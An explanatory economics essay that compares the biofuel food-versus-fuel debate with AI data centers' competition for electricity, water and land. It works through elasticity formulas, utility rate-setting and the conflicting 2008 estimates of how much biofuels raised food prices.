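# Food Versus Fuel and AI: What the Biofuel Controversy Shows About Data Centers' Demand for Electricity, Water and Land

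## The biofuel controversy and the rise of AI data centers

"Food versus fuel" refers to a dispute over motor fuel made from crops. Vehicles can run on alcohol from corn or sugarcane and on diesel from vegetable oil. From the mid-2000s, the United States and the European Union required fuel companies to sell large amounts of both. Critics argued that these requirements raised food prices for the poor and pushed farmers to clear forest and grassland. Defenders answered that the effects were small, or that oil prices, droughts and export bans caused most of what people blamed on biofuels. Economists have argued over the evidence for two decades.

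A similar argument is now made about data centers, the buildings full of computers and cooling equipment that train and run AI, among other uses. Data centers buy electricity, water and land that households, farms and other firms also want. The biofuel record is longer and economists have studied it far more thoroughly, so it is a reasonable source of evidence on how such competition turns out. However, corn and electricity are different goods and reach their buyers in different ways.

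### How crops become fuel

Most American ethanol comes from dry mills, which handled 92.6% of the corn that went into fuel in July 2026, according to Feed & Grain. A dry mill grinds the whole kernel, cooks it with water and adds enzymes that break the starch into sugar. Yeast ferments the sugar into alcohol, which the mill distills off. The mill sells the remaining protein, fat and fiber as an animal feed called distillers grains. A 56-pound bushel yields nearly 3 gallons of ethanol and roughly 17 pounds of feed. Because a little under a third of the corn, by weight, goes back to livestock, any figure for corn "used for ethanol" overstates what the food system loses.

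Sugarcane is simpler to process because its juice already contains sugar, so the mill can skip the enzymes. Brazil built its ethanol industry on cane from 1975. Producers can also react soybean, rapeseed or palm oil with methanol to make biodiesel, or treat it with hydrogen to make a fuel almost identical to petroleum diesel. The crop or oil that goes into any of these processes is called the feedstock.

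Governments had several reasons to back these fuels. After the oil shocks of the 1970s, relying on imported oil looked dangerous, and in 1978 the United States gave a tax break to "gasohol", a blend of gasoline and ethanol. Farm states wanted another buyer for corn, which still sold for only around $2 a bushel in the early 2000s. Climate change later became another reason, because a growing plant takes in the carbon that the fuel releases when it burns. But tractors, fertilizer production and distilleries use fossil fuel, and newly cleared cropland can release a lot of carbon.

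### From an early warning to a legal requirement

The objection that biofuels compete with food is nearly as old as the subsidies for them. In *Food or Fuel*, Lester Brown (1980), president of the Worldwatch Institute, an environmental research group, described a new competition for the world's cropland. That July, a columnist in The Christian Science Monitor's *Let them eat gasohol* quoted the paper's prediction of direct competition between "the affluent minority, who own the world's automobiles" and the poor. This was mostly a forecast at the time, and seven years later ethanol still used only about 4% of the US corn crop.

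Congress expanded the business with two laws. The Energy Policy Act of 2005 created the Renewable Fuel Standard (RFS), a blending mandate, which requires fuel suppliers to include a set amount or share of biofuel in what they sell. It started at 4 billion gallons for 2006 and was to reach 7.5 billion in 2012. A second law, in December 2007, raised the target to 36 billion gallons by 2022, of which corn ethanol could supply at most 15 billion. The European Union followed in 2009 with a directive that required each member state to get 10% of its transport energy from renewable sources by 2020. In practice that meant mainly biofuels, and mainly biodiesel among them.

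The table shows how much of the American corn crop went to ethanol. The figures through 2015 come from *U.S. Total Corn Production and Corn Used for Fuel Ethanol Production*, a series built on US Department of Agriculture (USDA) data. The last row is the USDA's November 2026 forecast, from AgriNews' *USDA projects tighter crop ending stocks* (2026). Each percentage is the corn used for ethanol divided by total corn production.

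| Crop year | Corn crop (billion bushels) | Corn used for ethanol (billion bushels) | Share of crop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 9.9 | 0.6 | 6% |
| 2005 | 11.1 | 1.6 | 14% |
| 2007 | 13.0 | 3.0 | 23% |
| 2010 | 12.4 | 5.0 | 40% |
| 2012 (drought) | 10.8 | 4.6 | 43% |
| 2015 | 13.6 | 5.2 | 38% |
| 2026 (forecast) | 15.9 | 5.65 | 36% |

About two-thirds of the growth in corn used for ethanol came between 2005 and 2010. By 2010 almost all US gasoline contained 10% ethanol, which left little room for more. Output has risen slowly since then, to 16.22 billion gallons in 2024, a record at the time according to Iowa Farm Bureau's *Ethanol Production, Corn Usage, Prices, and Exports*. Estimates of ethanol's share of US corn can be confusing partly because they use different denominators. Ates (2024), in *Corn-based ethanol production in the United States has plateaued in recent years*, put ethanol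 at over 40% of US corn use. The 2026 forecast gives a similar share, about 44%, excluding exports and corn in storage. The same bushels are 36% of the whole crop, or about a quarter after a rough allowance for distillers grains.

The ethanol boom had other likely causes besides the RFS. Brown's *Cars and People Compete for Grain* dates the turning point to Hurricane Katrina in 2005, when oil passed $60 a barrel and ethanol distilleries became very profitable. Refiners also needed a replacement for MTBE, a gasoline additive that had contaminated groundwater and that almost 20 states had banned by 2006. *Has Ethanol Changed the Long-Term Growth in Total US Corn Use?* (Zulauf, 2026) attributes the surge between 2005 and 2010 to both the MTBE ban and the RFS. With oil that expensive and MTBE gone, a good deal of ethanol would probably have been made anyway, so measuring the law's own effect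 requires a counterfactual estimate of what would have happened without it. Studies of biofuels differ in whether they measure the effect of ethanol or only the effect of the mandate.

By Zulauf's figures, corn use in the category that includes ethanol grew by 3.4 billion bushels between 2005 and 2010, while the corn fed to animals fell by 1.3 billion. Distillers grains left over from ethanol production replaced much of that feed, since processing an extra 3.4 billion bushels yields feed weighing as much as about 1 billion bushels of corn. Zulauf also argues that ethanol has had little or no effect on the long-run growth of total US corn use, because it mostly held back other uses. The statistical support for this is weak, because the test does find a difference between the trends before and after 2005 at 89% confidence, not far below the usual 95% threshold.

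### The food price rises

In *Cars are grabbing world's grain supply*, Brown (2006) renewed his criticism with figures that newspapers and campaigners could repeat. He projected that world grain use would grow by 20 million tons in 2006, and that 14 million tons of that growth would go to fuel for American cars. He also wrote that the grain needed to fill a 25-gallon SUV tank with ethanol would feed one person for a year. The second claim holds up, because at today's yield the tank takes a bit over 8 bushels of corn, or some 210 kilograms, which provides about 2,100 calories a day for a year. But it leaves out the distillers grains, and few drivers fill up with pure ethanol; a tank of ordinary American gasoline contains a tenth as much.

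Prices were starting to climb by then. In January 2007 Mexicans marched against the price of tortillas. That spring the economists C. Ford Runge and Benjamin Senauer published *How Biofuels Could Starve the Poor* in the magazine *Foreign Affairs*. In a passage that the World Bank posted on its blog, they reported corn futures above $4.38 a bushel, the highest in ten years. They also cited studies in which the world's poor eat about half a percent fewer calories for every one percent rise in the average price of all major staples.

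That last figure is an elasticity, the percentage change in the quantity people buy (or producers supply) when the price changes by one percent. Taken at face value, an elasticity of about −0.5 means that a 20% rise in all staple prices would cut the calories of the poor by about 10%. The cut would be smaller if only corn became more expensive, because families could switch to rice.

*Fuels vs. food*, a reply to Runge and Senauer also published on the Bank's blog, argued that American corn mostly feeds animals and that higher grain prices help farmers in poor countries. Defenders of ethanol still make both points, which are true but incomplete. Feed corn and food crops compete for the same fields, so it matters little that the corn goes to animals, and whether poor farmers gain depends on how many of them sell more food than they buy.

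From January 2005 to June 2008 the world price of corn almost tripled, wheat rose 127% and rice 170%. Riots broke out in several poor countries, including Haiti and Egypt. In October 2007 Jean Ziegler, the United Nations' expert on the right to food, called turning food crops into fuel a crime against humanity. Economists' estimates of how much biofuels contributed to the rise in food prices ranged from a small part to about three-quarters. Very little rice is made into fuel, so biofuel production cannot directly explain the increase in rice prices.

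Prices fell with the financial crisis in late 2008 and then climbed again. A drought led Russia to ban wheat exports in August 2010, world food prices set a record early in 2011, and drought ruined much of the American corn crop in the summer of 2012. After that harvest, the use of corn for fuel fell by 7% from the year before and feed use by about 4%, according to the Alternative Fuels Data Center, a government statistics website. Exports fell by more than half, from 1.5 billion bushels to 0.7 billion. This was only one year, and Brazil filled some of the gap by exporting more corn, but most of the adjustment still fell on foreign buyers, some of them in countries much poorer than the United States. Governments on both sides of the Atlantic later argued over waivers and caps.

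### What data centers use

The Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026) defines a data center as a physical facility that houses and runs large computer systems, including servers, storage devices and network equipment. Its main input is electricity, practically all of which the computers turn into heat. Operators often remove this heat by evaporating water. Sometimes they use chillers or sealed liquid loops, which need less water but can need more power. A large campus covers hundreds of acres, which is small by farming standards; the corn for this year's ethanol takes about 31 million acres at forecast yields. AI data centers differ from others in how much power they use in a small space. By 2027, a single rack of AI servers the size of a large refrigerator could draw as much power at its peak as 65 households, according to *The AI and energy nexus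 continues to evolve rapidly* from the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body.

The most detailed estimate for the United States comes from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a government research laboratory. In *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) estimate that data centers used 192 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours) in 2024, or 4.7% of the country's electricity. They expect 649 TWh in 2030, or 11.8%. To calculate electricity use, they count the servers that manufacturers ship, work out how many are still running, multiply by the average power each one draws, and add storage, networking, cooling and losses.

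Some of those inputs are uncertain. If AI servers that answer users' requests are busier than assumed, and draw more power while idle, the 2030 figure rises to 782 TWh with the same machines installed. Smith and colleagues also assume that every custom AI chip in their sales data ends up in the United States, which must push the estimate up somewhat. The estimate ranges from 521 TWh if all the uncertainties lower it to 843 TWh if they all raise it. *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026) cites Electric Power Research Institute figures with a similar starting point (4.5% in 2024) and an even wider range for 2030, 9% to 17%.

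Data centers' share of electricity demand is much smaller worldwide. The IEA estimates that they used 485 TWh in 2025 and projects that they will use 950 TWh in 2030, around 3% of global demand. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* puts total consumption in 2025 at 28,600 TWh, so data centers used about 1.7% of it.

Most published totals for data-center electricity use cover ordinary computing, such as email, banking and video streaming, as well as AI. The IEA reports that consumption at AI-focused data centers grew by 50% in 2025, against 17% for all data centers, and expects it to triple by 2030. Unless electricity use at other data centers fell, these growth rates imply that AI-focused ones used at most about 210 TWh in 2025, less than half the total. Smith and colleagues expect AI servers to use 55% of data-center electricity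 in the United States in 2030. That is about 357 TWh, well above what all American data centers used in 2024, and it excludes the power for cooling the servers.

Data centers use a smaller share of American electricity than ethanol did of American corn, but their share is also growing quickly. Ethanol went from 14% to 40% of the corn crop in five years, and data centers are on course to go from about 5% to 12% of electricity use in six. By Brown's 2006 figures, fuel for American cars accounted for 70% of that year's growth in world grain use, while Smith and colleagues attribute 33% of the growth in US electricity demand from 2024 to 2030 to data centers. Neither Brown nor Smith and colleagues draw this comparison, and it isn't enough to determine the effect on prices, which also depends on how easily suppliers can produce more.

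Electricity prices are also harder to interpret than corn prices, because there are two of them. The wholesale price is what utilities and retailers pay generators for power. It rises with demand. Watten and colleagues explain that on a hot afternoon, grid operators call on increasingly expensive power stations to run the air conditioners, which pushes the price up. The retail rate is what a household or firm pays per kilowatt-hour, and it also has to cover the fixed costs of plants and wires, which stay the same however much electricity people use. A new customer can therefore raise the wholesale price while helping to cover those fixed costs, so whether retail rates rise or fall is an empirical question. Roughly 70% of Americans say they would oppose a data center near them, and higher utility bills are among the main complaints.

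Ethanol used a great deal of corn, and data centers will use a great deal of electricity. A large new buyer can take supplies from others, but it can also prompt producers to make more or share costs that others would have borne alone. Evidence is needed to determine when a large new use of a shared resource leaves other people worse off.

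## Economic theory: how a large new buyer changes prices for everyone else

In an ordinary market, a large new buyer pushes the price up until producers' extra output and other buyers' cutbacks together equal the amount the new buyer takes. For grain, this gives a formula simple enough to work by hand. Electricity needs a separate calculation because retail rates include fixed costs.

### The formula for grain

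Suppose a new buyer wants an amount equal to 5% of everything a market produces, and the price rises by P percent as a result. Producers then supply more, by P times the supply elasticity. Existing buyers purchase less, by P times the demand elasticity (ignoring its minus sign). The market balances when the extra supply and the forgone purchases together equal 5%. Rearranging gives:

percentage price rise = percentage demand shift ÷ (supply elasticity + demand elasticity)

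*Identifying Agricultural Demand and Supply Elasticities* (Berry, Roberts and Schlenker, 2012) uses the effect of harvest shocks on prices to estimate a supply elasticity of 0.11 and a demand elasticity of −0.05 for the world's corn, wheat, rice and soybeans, added together as calories. The US ethanol mandate required roughly 5% of these calories, according to *Identifying Supply and Demand Elasticities of Agricultural Commodities* (Roberts and Schlenker, 2010). Dividing 5% by 0.16, the sum of the two elasticities ignoring the minus sign, gives a price rise of about 31%.

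A 31% price rise increases output by 3.4% and cuts other uses by 1.6%, so extra production supplies about two-thirds of the grain the new buyer takes and other users give up the rest. Berry and colleagues estimate that this reduction equals a year's calories for 132 million people. Animals eat much of this grain, so the figure isn't a count of people going hungry.

If a third of the calories return as distillers grains fed to livestock, the new buyer's net purchase is 3.3% of the market and the price rise falls to about 21%.

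Both elasticities are small, so modest errors in them greatly change the estimated price increase. With a supply elasticity of 0.2, the original 5% shift would raise the price by 20%, and with 0.05 it would raise it by 50%. The statistical models that Berry and colleagues report give a narrower range, 29% to 39%. The formula is a straight-line approximation. If both elasticities stay constant as the price rises, the exact answer for the first example is about 36%.

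The choice of market matters even more. Ethanol took about a third of American corn at the time, and putting 33% into the formula with the same elasticities would give a price rise of over 200%. Ethanol could not plausibly have raised prices by anything close to that, because users of American corn can switch to other grains or buy from other countries. Roberts and Schlenker point out that the prices of the four crops move closely together, which is a good reason to treat them as one world market.

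Economists usually expect a price rise to fade as producers have time to expand production. Berry and colleagues found little sign of this for grain. Allowing farmers two more years to respond barely raised the supply elasticity. Farmland prices also rose almost in proportion to crop prices, which makes sense only if land buyers expected high crop prices to last. But land buyers can be wrong, and two years is a short time for judging how much farmers will eventually expand.

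A price rise also moves money from buyers to sellers. Berry and colleagues estimate that a 30% rise costs the world's food consumers $180 billion a year, most of which goes to farmers and landowners as higher income. Higher electricity prices can have a similar effect.

### Why a new customer can lower electricity rates

An essay in the journal American Affairs describes utility rate-setting as "one big division problem". Regulators add up the utility's costs, including a return on its investment, and divide by the amount it sells. In a grain market, every buyer pays roughly what it costs to produce the last and most expensive ton, whereas a utility's customers pay something closer to the average cost. A new customer lowers that average whenever it costs less than the average to serve.

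Suppose a hypothetical utility sells 100 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year at $120 per megawatt-hour (MWh), or 12 cents per kilowatt-hour, to cover $12 billion in costs. A data center then buys another 10 TWh. If serving it costs $80 per MWh, total costs rise to $12.8 billion, but the average cost across all 110 TWh falls to about $116 per MWh. If serving it costs $160 per MWh, the average rises to about $124. The average rises only if serving the data center costs more than the old average of $120.

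Figures in Watten and colleagues' appendix suggest that $80 is realistic. From 2014 to 2016, wholesale power cost around $40 per MWh in the Northeast, while the average American retail rate was about $120. If the grid is short of capacity, serving the new customer also requires new power plants. A gas plant's fixed costs are typically about $20 per MWh. Even after adding a recent 60% rise in construction costs and a 15% safety margin, Watten and colleagues get less than $40, which brings the total to under $80. But the wholesale price is a decade old, and the total excludes new transmission lines, which could be expensive for a remote site.

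Existing customers can pay more even when the average cost falls, because a data center may not pay the average. Suppose a data center costs $80 per MWh to serve but negotiates a rate of $70. Everyone else then has to cover $12.1 billion, or $121 per MWh, although the average cost over all customers has fallen to $116. By contrast, a data center that costs $160 to serve and pays $160 does not change what other customers pay. Some utilities therefore offer large-load tariffs, which are special terms for very large customers and can require a data center to pay for what was built to serve it.

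The data center also has to keep buying electricity. If half of the $80 pays for new plants and lines, the utility has committed to $400 million a year in fixed costs. If the data center closed or never opened, the remaining customers would owe $12.4 billion and their rate would be $124.

### When the wholesale price rises for everyone

The calculation so far assumes that the new load does not change the price of existing supplies. In a wholesale market, all sellers receive about the same price in a given hour. If a data center raises that price, a utility pays more for every unit it buys there, including those it was already buying.

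Suppose the invented utility spends $50 of its $120 on wholesale power, and the data center that costs $80 to serve also raises the wholesale price by 10%, taking the $50 to $55. If the utility buys all its power at the market price, the average is about $121 instead of $116, and existing customers lose. A wholesale rise of about 7% would cancel the saving. If the utility had bought half its power in advance at fixed prices, the rise would have to be about 15% to do so.

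*From Grid to Chip* (2026) cites an estimate that data centers raised American wholesale electricity prices by 2% to 6% between 2021 and 2025, and by more in regions where they cluster. In the invented utility, an increase of 2% to 6% would offset about a quarter to four-fifths of the saving.

The extra money goes to the owners of existing power plants, much as money from expensive corn goes to farmers. Watten and colleagues acknowledge this transfer in a footnote. They expect it to matter when the new demand is large or when developers can't build freely, and it is worst where utilities have no long-term contracts. A utility that owns its plants is largely protected, because it pays for the additional fuel and equipment but doesn't pay a higher price for the power it already generates.

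### When existing users recover their losses

Crampes and Estache (2026), in *On the predictability of the effects of data centers electricity demand shocks*, work out what happens before and after new plants arrive. Their model has one type of power plant, with a constant running cost and a constant building cost per unit of capacity. Existing users value each additional unit of electricity less than the one before. At the start, capacity is just enough for these users, and the price equals the running cost plus the building cost.

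When a data center arrives, capacity can't change at first, so the supply elasticity in the grain formula is zero. The price has to rise until existing users give up as much electricity as the data center takes, and both they and the data center pay the higher price. Watten and colleagues cite about −0.1 as a central estimate of households' and firms' short-run price elasticity of demand for electricity. At that elasticity, a data center that takes 5% of capacity would raise the price by 50%. Real grids have spare capacity in most hours, so this estimate fits peak hours better than a year's average.

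In the long run, investors build plants until the price again equals the cost of building and running them. Capacity grows by exactly the amount the data center uses, and existing users return to their old price and consumption. Supply elasticity is effectively infinite. Crampes and Estache say this recovery requires that the data center finance the capacity it needs and not have too much bargaining power.

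The result also depends on new plants costing the same as old ones. If they cost more, the price in a single-price market would settle above its old level. The model leaves out the network of wires, so existing users can't gain by sharing its fixed costs with the new buyer. That is the main reason Crampes and Estache predict at best a return to the old price, while Watten and colleagues predict lower rates.

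In the model, existing users can come out ahead only through bargaining. Crampes and Estache first consider a regulator that fully protects existing users while the data center and the utility negotiate. The two sides agree on how much capacity to build and argue only about the price. The stronger the data center's bargaining position, the closer its price gets to the cost of supply. If the price falls all the way to that cost, the utility earns nothing from the deal and has no reason to sign.

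They then let the regulator bargain on behalf of existing users. The amount built is again the same, but the gains go to whoever has the most power. A strong regulator can win all the gains for existing users, while a powerless or corrupt one leaves those users with a bill so high that they are barely better off than if they rejected the deal. That bill could be very high because households can't easily leave their utility.

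Under the model, it is sometimes best to turn the data center away. One such case is a project whose output is worth little and whose benefits mostly go elsewhere. In another, the data center's output is so valuable that the calculated optimum would drive existing users out of the market entirely, which Crampes and Estache call politically unacceptable. This happens because the model values electricity by what users would pay, so a poor household's lighting counts for little compared with a rich firm's computing. Critics of biofuels had the same objection to letting motorists bid against the poor for grain.

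How long existing users have to wait therefore matters. A data center takes about 18 months to build, according to *Paying for Power in the Age of AI*, an article in the energy newsletter Knowledge Problem. Crampes and Estache write that new grid capacity can take two to four times as long. If AI demand keeps growing every year, the "short run" could last a long time, because new data centers would keep opening before the power plants for the previous ones were ready.

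Investors may also build too little. Crosier, Onghai and Sircar (2026), in *AI for AI*, model the Texas market, assuming that data centers respond less to price than other users do. In their model, if supply stays fixed while data centers add 6 gigawatts of demand a year and other demand grows by 3%, the wholesale price rises from $30 to $60 per MWh in ten years and data centers crowd out other users. If supply grows fast enough, the price falls.

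But each new plant lowers the price that existing plants receive, and in the model this can stop investment even while demand is rising. Crosier and colleagues get this result with a single investor who owns all the generation. The problem should be smaller in a competitive market, because a newcomer has no existing plants whose revenue would fall.

### A legal mandate and a buyer that barely notices the price

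The grain formula treats the new buyer's purchases as fixed. This is accurate when a blending mandate is binding, because the required volume stays the same whatever corn costs. Without a mandate, distilleries' purchases depend on the price of corn. At $4 a bushel, each gallon of ethanol takes more than $1.30 of corn, before subtracting the value of the leftover feed. If corn doubles in price, a distillery has to charge much more for ethanol or stop producing it.

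No law makes AI firms buy electricity, but their demand may respond to its price about as little as demand set by a mandate does. *AI datacenter cost breakdown*, by the research group Epoch AI, models a data center with 1 gigawatt of computing equipment. The data center runs at 71% of capacity and uses 14% more power than its computers alone, and its electricity costs 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour. That comes to about $590 million a year for electricity, or about 7% of the total annual cost of $8.5 billion, which includes the cost of the buildings and chips spread over their lifetimes.

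Electricity is an even smaller share of the price of renting AI chips. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) uses a market price of $2.40 an hour to rent one H100, a common AI chip, and an average draw of 7.3 kilowatts for a machine with eight of them. With Epoch AI's electricity price and allowance for cooling and losses, the power for one chip costs about 9 cents an hour, or under 4% of the rent.

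The economist John Quiggin uses a much higher figure in *AI Electricity Use*. For a rough calculation, he assumes that electricity makes up 25% of what OpenAI spends on answering queries. This looks too high, because electricity would have to cost about 37 cents per kilowatt-hour to reach that share in Epoch AI's model.

Electricity's 7% share of the cost of computing implies that data centers' demand for it responds weakly to price. If the price of electricity doubled, computing would cost 7% more. Suppose customers then bought 7% less computing, an elasticity of −1, so data centers used 7% less electricity. The elasticity of their demand for electricity would be about −0.07, close to the −0.05 that Berry and colleagues estimate for staple crops. This comparison does not appear in any of these sources, and the −1 for computing is a guess. Over several years, firms could switch to more efficient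 chips, which would make the response stronger.

Once a data center is running, its owner has even less reason to cut back on electricity. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts the typical construction cost at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware. The owner has spent that money whether or not the chips are running. A chip rented out at $2.40 an hour would still cover its power bill if electricity cost $2 per kilowatt-hour, over 20 times the price in Epoch AI's model.

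Newkirk and colleagues find that speed matters more to these firms than the price of power. They compare a grid connection with off-grid gas plants and off-grid solar panels with batteries, counting the computing a firm loses while it waits. With that loss included, off-grid solar is the cheapest option in 85% of American locations, although its power is rarely the cheapest. In West Texas, that power costs 27 cents per kilowatt-hour. The study models what firms should do, not what they have done. It also estimates the wait for a grid connection from the queues that power plants face, which may differ from those for data centers.

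In the grain example, an insensitive buyer raises the price by about 31%, while a newcomer with an elasticity of −1 would raise it by about 24% because it would buy less as the price rose. The gap widens as the newcomer's share of the market grows. An insensitive buyer also leaves other people to absorb most of any shortage, such as one caused by a drought or a heat wave.

On the other hand, if power is only 7% of their costs, AI firms can afford the plants and lines they need. That makes the first of Crampes and Estache's conditions easier to meet, provided a regulator insists on it.

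AI demand differs from a mandate in other ways. The US mandate capped how much corn ethanol could count toward it, while nothing caps the electricity AI firms may want. A mandate also lasts until the government changes it, whereas AI firms could cancel projects within months if investors lost confidence. An AI firm can also choose among regions, so its demand on any one grid may respond more to price than its total demand does.

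### What theory predicts for each resource

Grain can be stored for years and shipped around the world. Roberts and Schlenker explain that traders store it when it is plentiful and sell it when it is scarce, which evens out prices until stocks run low. A new buyer in one country should therefore raise prices a little everywhere, and much more after a run of bad harvests.

Electricity is expensive to store and can go only where power lines run. Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* stresses that a small number of grids serve most of the world's data centers. On Epoch AI's assumptions, a 1-gigawatt data center uses about 7 TWh a year. That is about 0.2% of American electricity, but it would be 7% of what the invented utility sells.

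Wholesale prices in such a region should rise until new supply arrives. Newkirk and colleagues assume that solar panels with batteries take two years, and report waits of four to seven years for new gas turbines. Retail rates could rise or fall, depending on how much it costs to serve the new load and how much of that cost the data center pays.

Water is heavy and cheap, so it is rarely worth moving far, and the market is usually a town's supply or a river basin. Suppliers tend to charge what it costs to treat and deliver water, and some users pump their own under a permit or a legal right, so the price may hardly change when water becomes scarce. Theory predicts that a large new user would first lower water levels in rivers and wells or lead to restrictions on use, and would raise bills later if the town has to pay for a new source.

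Land can't move, and farmers add cropland slowly. Berry and colleagues estimate that a 10% rise in crop prices expands the area under the four staple crops by about 1%. Ethanol affected land use through crop prices, so it could lead farmers to clear land far from any distillery. Data centers buy land directly and need much less of it. A 1,000-acre site at $100,000 an acre would cost $100 million, about 0.2% of the $44 billion it costs to build a 1-gigawatt data center. Developers can therefore outbid almost any farmer for a particular site, but they buy too few sites to affect food prices. Models of long-run growth are needed to assess whether a far larger AI sector could outbid people for land in general.

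| | Grain | Electricity | Water | Land |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market size | World harvest; US ethanol takes about 5% of staple calories | Regional grid; one large data center can take several percent | Town supply or river basin | Local for building sites; worldwide for crops |
| Tradability | High | Only where lines have room | Low | None, though crops trade |
| Storability | Years | Hours, at a cost | Months or years, where there are reservoirs or aquifers | Does not apply |
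| Speed of new supply | One season to plant more; longer to clear land | About two years for solar with batteries; longer for gas plants | Usually years | Total nearly fixed; slow conversion to crops |
| Way of pricing | World market price | Wholesale markets, plus retail rates based largely on average cost | Mostly cost of delivery, or rights and permits | Market price of each site |
| Predicted effect of a large new buyer | Higher prices worldwide, with spikes when stocks are low | Higher regional wholesale prices until supply catches up; retail rates up or down | Local shortage before any price rise | From ethanol, more cropland worldwide; from data centers, expensive sites and little effect on food |

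## Models and price data: how much biofuels raised crop prices

In 2008 a World Bank economist put biofuels' share of the rise in food prices at 70–75%, and the White House put it at 3%. Most of the gap arises because the two figures are percentages of different things. Some of it reflects disagreement about how crop markets work, which economists have since tried to settle with simulation models, harvest records and data on grain storage.

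### What the 2008 estimates measured

According to Urbanchuk (2008), in *Critique of World Bank Working Paper "A Note of Rising Food Prices"*, a consultant's rebuttal, someone leaked a draft of the World Bank paper to The Guardian before publication, and the draft blamed biofuels for three-quarters of the increase in food prices. The published version, *A Note on Rising Food Prices* (Mitchell, 2008), used an index of internationally traded food commodities, which rose 130% between January 2002 and June 2008. Mitchell estimated that higher energy costs added 15–20% to the export prices of American crops and that the weak dollar added about 20%. Together these account for 35–40 points of the 130, or 25–30% of the rise. He attributed most of the other 70–75% to biofuels, along with low grain stocks, shifts in land use, speculation and export bans, which he saw as consequences of biofuels.

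The figure is therefore what remains after subtracting two other causes, an approach Mitchell calls ad hoc. The subtraction also treats percentage increases as additive, although they compound. On a logarithmic scale, which accounts for compounding, the remainder is 56–61% of the rise.

Biofuels' share of the remainder depends on long chains of cause and effect. Between 2001 and 2007, the main wheat exporters planted an extra 8.4 million hectares of rapeseed and sunflower. Mitchell calculates that wheat on this land would have kept world stocks near their 2001 level. That assumes people and animals would have eaten none of the extra wheat, although lower prices would have encouraged them to. He also counts the rice panic toward biofuels' share. India banned rice exports in October 2007 as wheat prices surged, other countries followed, and rice almost tripled in price between January and April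 2008. Biofuels may well have helped cause this, but governments chose to ban exports, and another economist could reasonably count the bans as a separate cause.

The 3% comes from Edward Lazear, who chaired President Bush's Council of Economic Advisers. In *Testimony of Edward P. Lazear* (2008), he considered only corn ethanol, and only one year's growth in it. He estimated that this growth explained 13 percentage points of the 37% rise in corn prices in the year to March 2008, or about a third. But corn has a small weight in the International Monetary Fund's (IMF) food index, so ethanol accounted for only 1.2 points of the index's 43% rise, or about 3% of it, even with spillovers to other crops included.

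Lazear left out biodiesel, which Mitchell estimated accounted for about a third of the growth in world vegetable oil use from 2004 to 2007. He also attributed up to 5.5 of the 13 points to corn ethanol made outside the United States. That share is hard to reconcile with Mitchell's figures, in which the United States turned 81 million tons of corn into ethanol and other countries about 5 million.

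Other 2008 estimates for corn were higher than a third. Mitchell cites estimates of 70% from the IMF and about 60% from the economist Keith Collins. In *The Role of Biofuels and Other Factors*, Collins pointed out that ethanol producers were expected to use 4.0 billion bushels in 2008/09, up from 2.1 billion two years earlier. That growth exceeded the entire expected increase in demand for corn.

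| Estimate | Share due to biofuels | Share of what | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mitchell | 70–75% | Rise in traded food commodity prices; includes export bans, speculation and low stocks | January 2002 to June 2008 |
| IMF, cited by Mitchell | 70% | Rise in corn prices | Not given |
| Collins, cited by Mitchell | About 60% | Rise in corn prices | 2006 to 2008 |
| Lazear | About 35% | Rise in corn prices; corn ethanol only | Year to March 2008 |
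| Lazear | 3% | Rise in the IMF food index; corn ethanol only | Year to March 2008 |

Economists changed the meaning of some figures when they repeated them. Mitchell describes Lazear's 3% as the amount by which ethanol raised retail food prices, but it was a share of the rise in an index of commodities. He also reports a finding from the International Food Policy Research Institute that the acceleration in biofuels made grain 30% more expensive. Elliott, in *Biofuels and Food Prices*, reports the same finding as 30% of the rise in grain prices. The two versions match only if grain prices exactly doubled. A week before Lazear testified, the agricultural economist Babcock (2008) told another Senate committee that much of the confusion over ethanol policy came from people answering different questions.

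A later review by the National Research Council, which advises the US government, found a range almost as wide. The nine estimates it collected of biofuels' share of the rise in corn prices in 2007–09 ran from 17% to 70%. Condon, Klemick and Wolverton (2013), in *Impacts of Ethanol Policy on Corn Prices*, note that even these studies examined different policies, regions and months.

Most of an American grocery bill pays for labor, packaging, transport and marketing, so grocery prices rise much less than crop prices. The National Research Council found that a 20–40% rise in the price of corn would add 1–2% to grocery prices in the United States. Poor households that buy lightly processed grain feel far more of the increase.

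### Simulation models

A simulation model starts with equations for how much of each crop farmers will grow and buyers will buy at any price. The modeler chooses elasticities and adjusts the equations until they reproduce the actual prices and quantities of a base year. They then run the model twice, once with more ethanol and once with less, keeping population, incomes and other influences the same. Each time, a computer finds the prices at which supply equals demand in every market. The difference between the two corn prices is the estimated effect of the extra ethanol. The formula for grain in the previous section gives the same kind of estimate for a single market.

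Some of these models, called partial equilibrium models, cover farming in detail, sometimes along with fuel markets, but leave out the rest of the economy. General equilibrium models cover the whole economy in less detail and allow labor and capital to move between industries when crop prices rise.

Condon and colleagues, economists at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), gathered 83 long-run estimates from 19 studies released between 2008 and 2013. The estimated effects on corn prices ranged from a slight fall to a rise of 72%. Much of this range arose because the studies modeled very different increases in ethanol. In its own analysis of the enlarged RFS, the EPA assumed that the market would produce 12 billion gallons of corn ethanol anyway, so the law added only 2.7 billion. A model by Wallace Tyner and co-authors, run with oil at $40 a barrel, projected no ethanol production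 without the law, so the law added 15 billion gallons.

Condon and colleagues therefore divided each price effect by the number of gallons added. The estimates from Tyner's model, which had ranged from 7% to 71%, narrowed to 3.4–4.8% per billion gallons. Across all 19 studies, an extra billion gallons of corn ethanol raised the price of corn by 2.9% on average, which they summarize as 2–3%.

They then used a meta-analysis, a statistical comparison of results from many studies, to find which assumptions explain the remaining differences. General equilibrium models give effects almost 2 percentage points lower per billion gallons than partial equilibrium models, probably in part because they tend to assume that supply responds more to price. Counting distillers grains lowers the estimate by 1.3 points. Moving the projection ten years later lowers it by about 1.7 points, since most modelers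 expect crop yields to keep improving. Studies that expand other biofuels at the same time find larger effects, because those fuels compete for the same land. These differences are large compared with the average effect of 2.9%, but the recorded assumptions together explain only about 40% of the variation.

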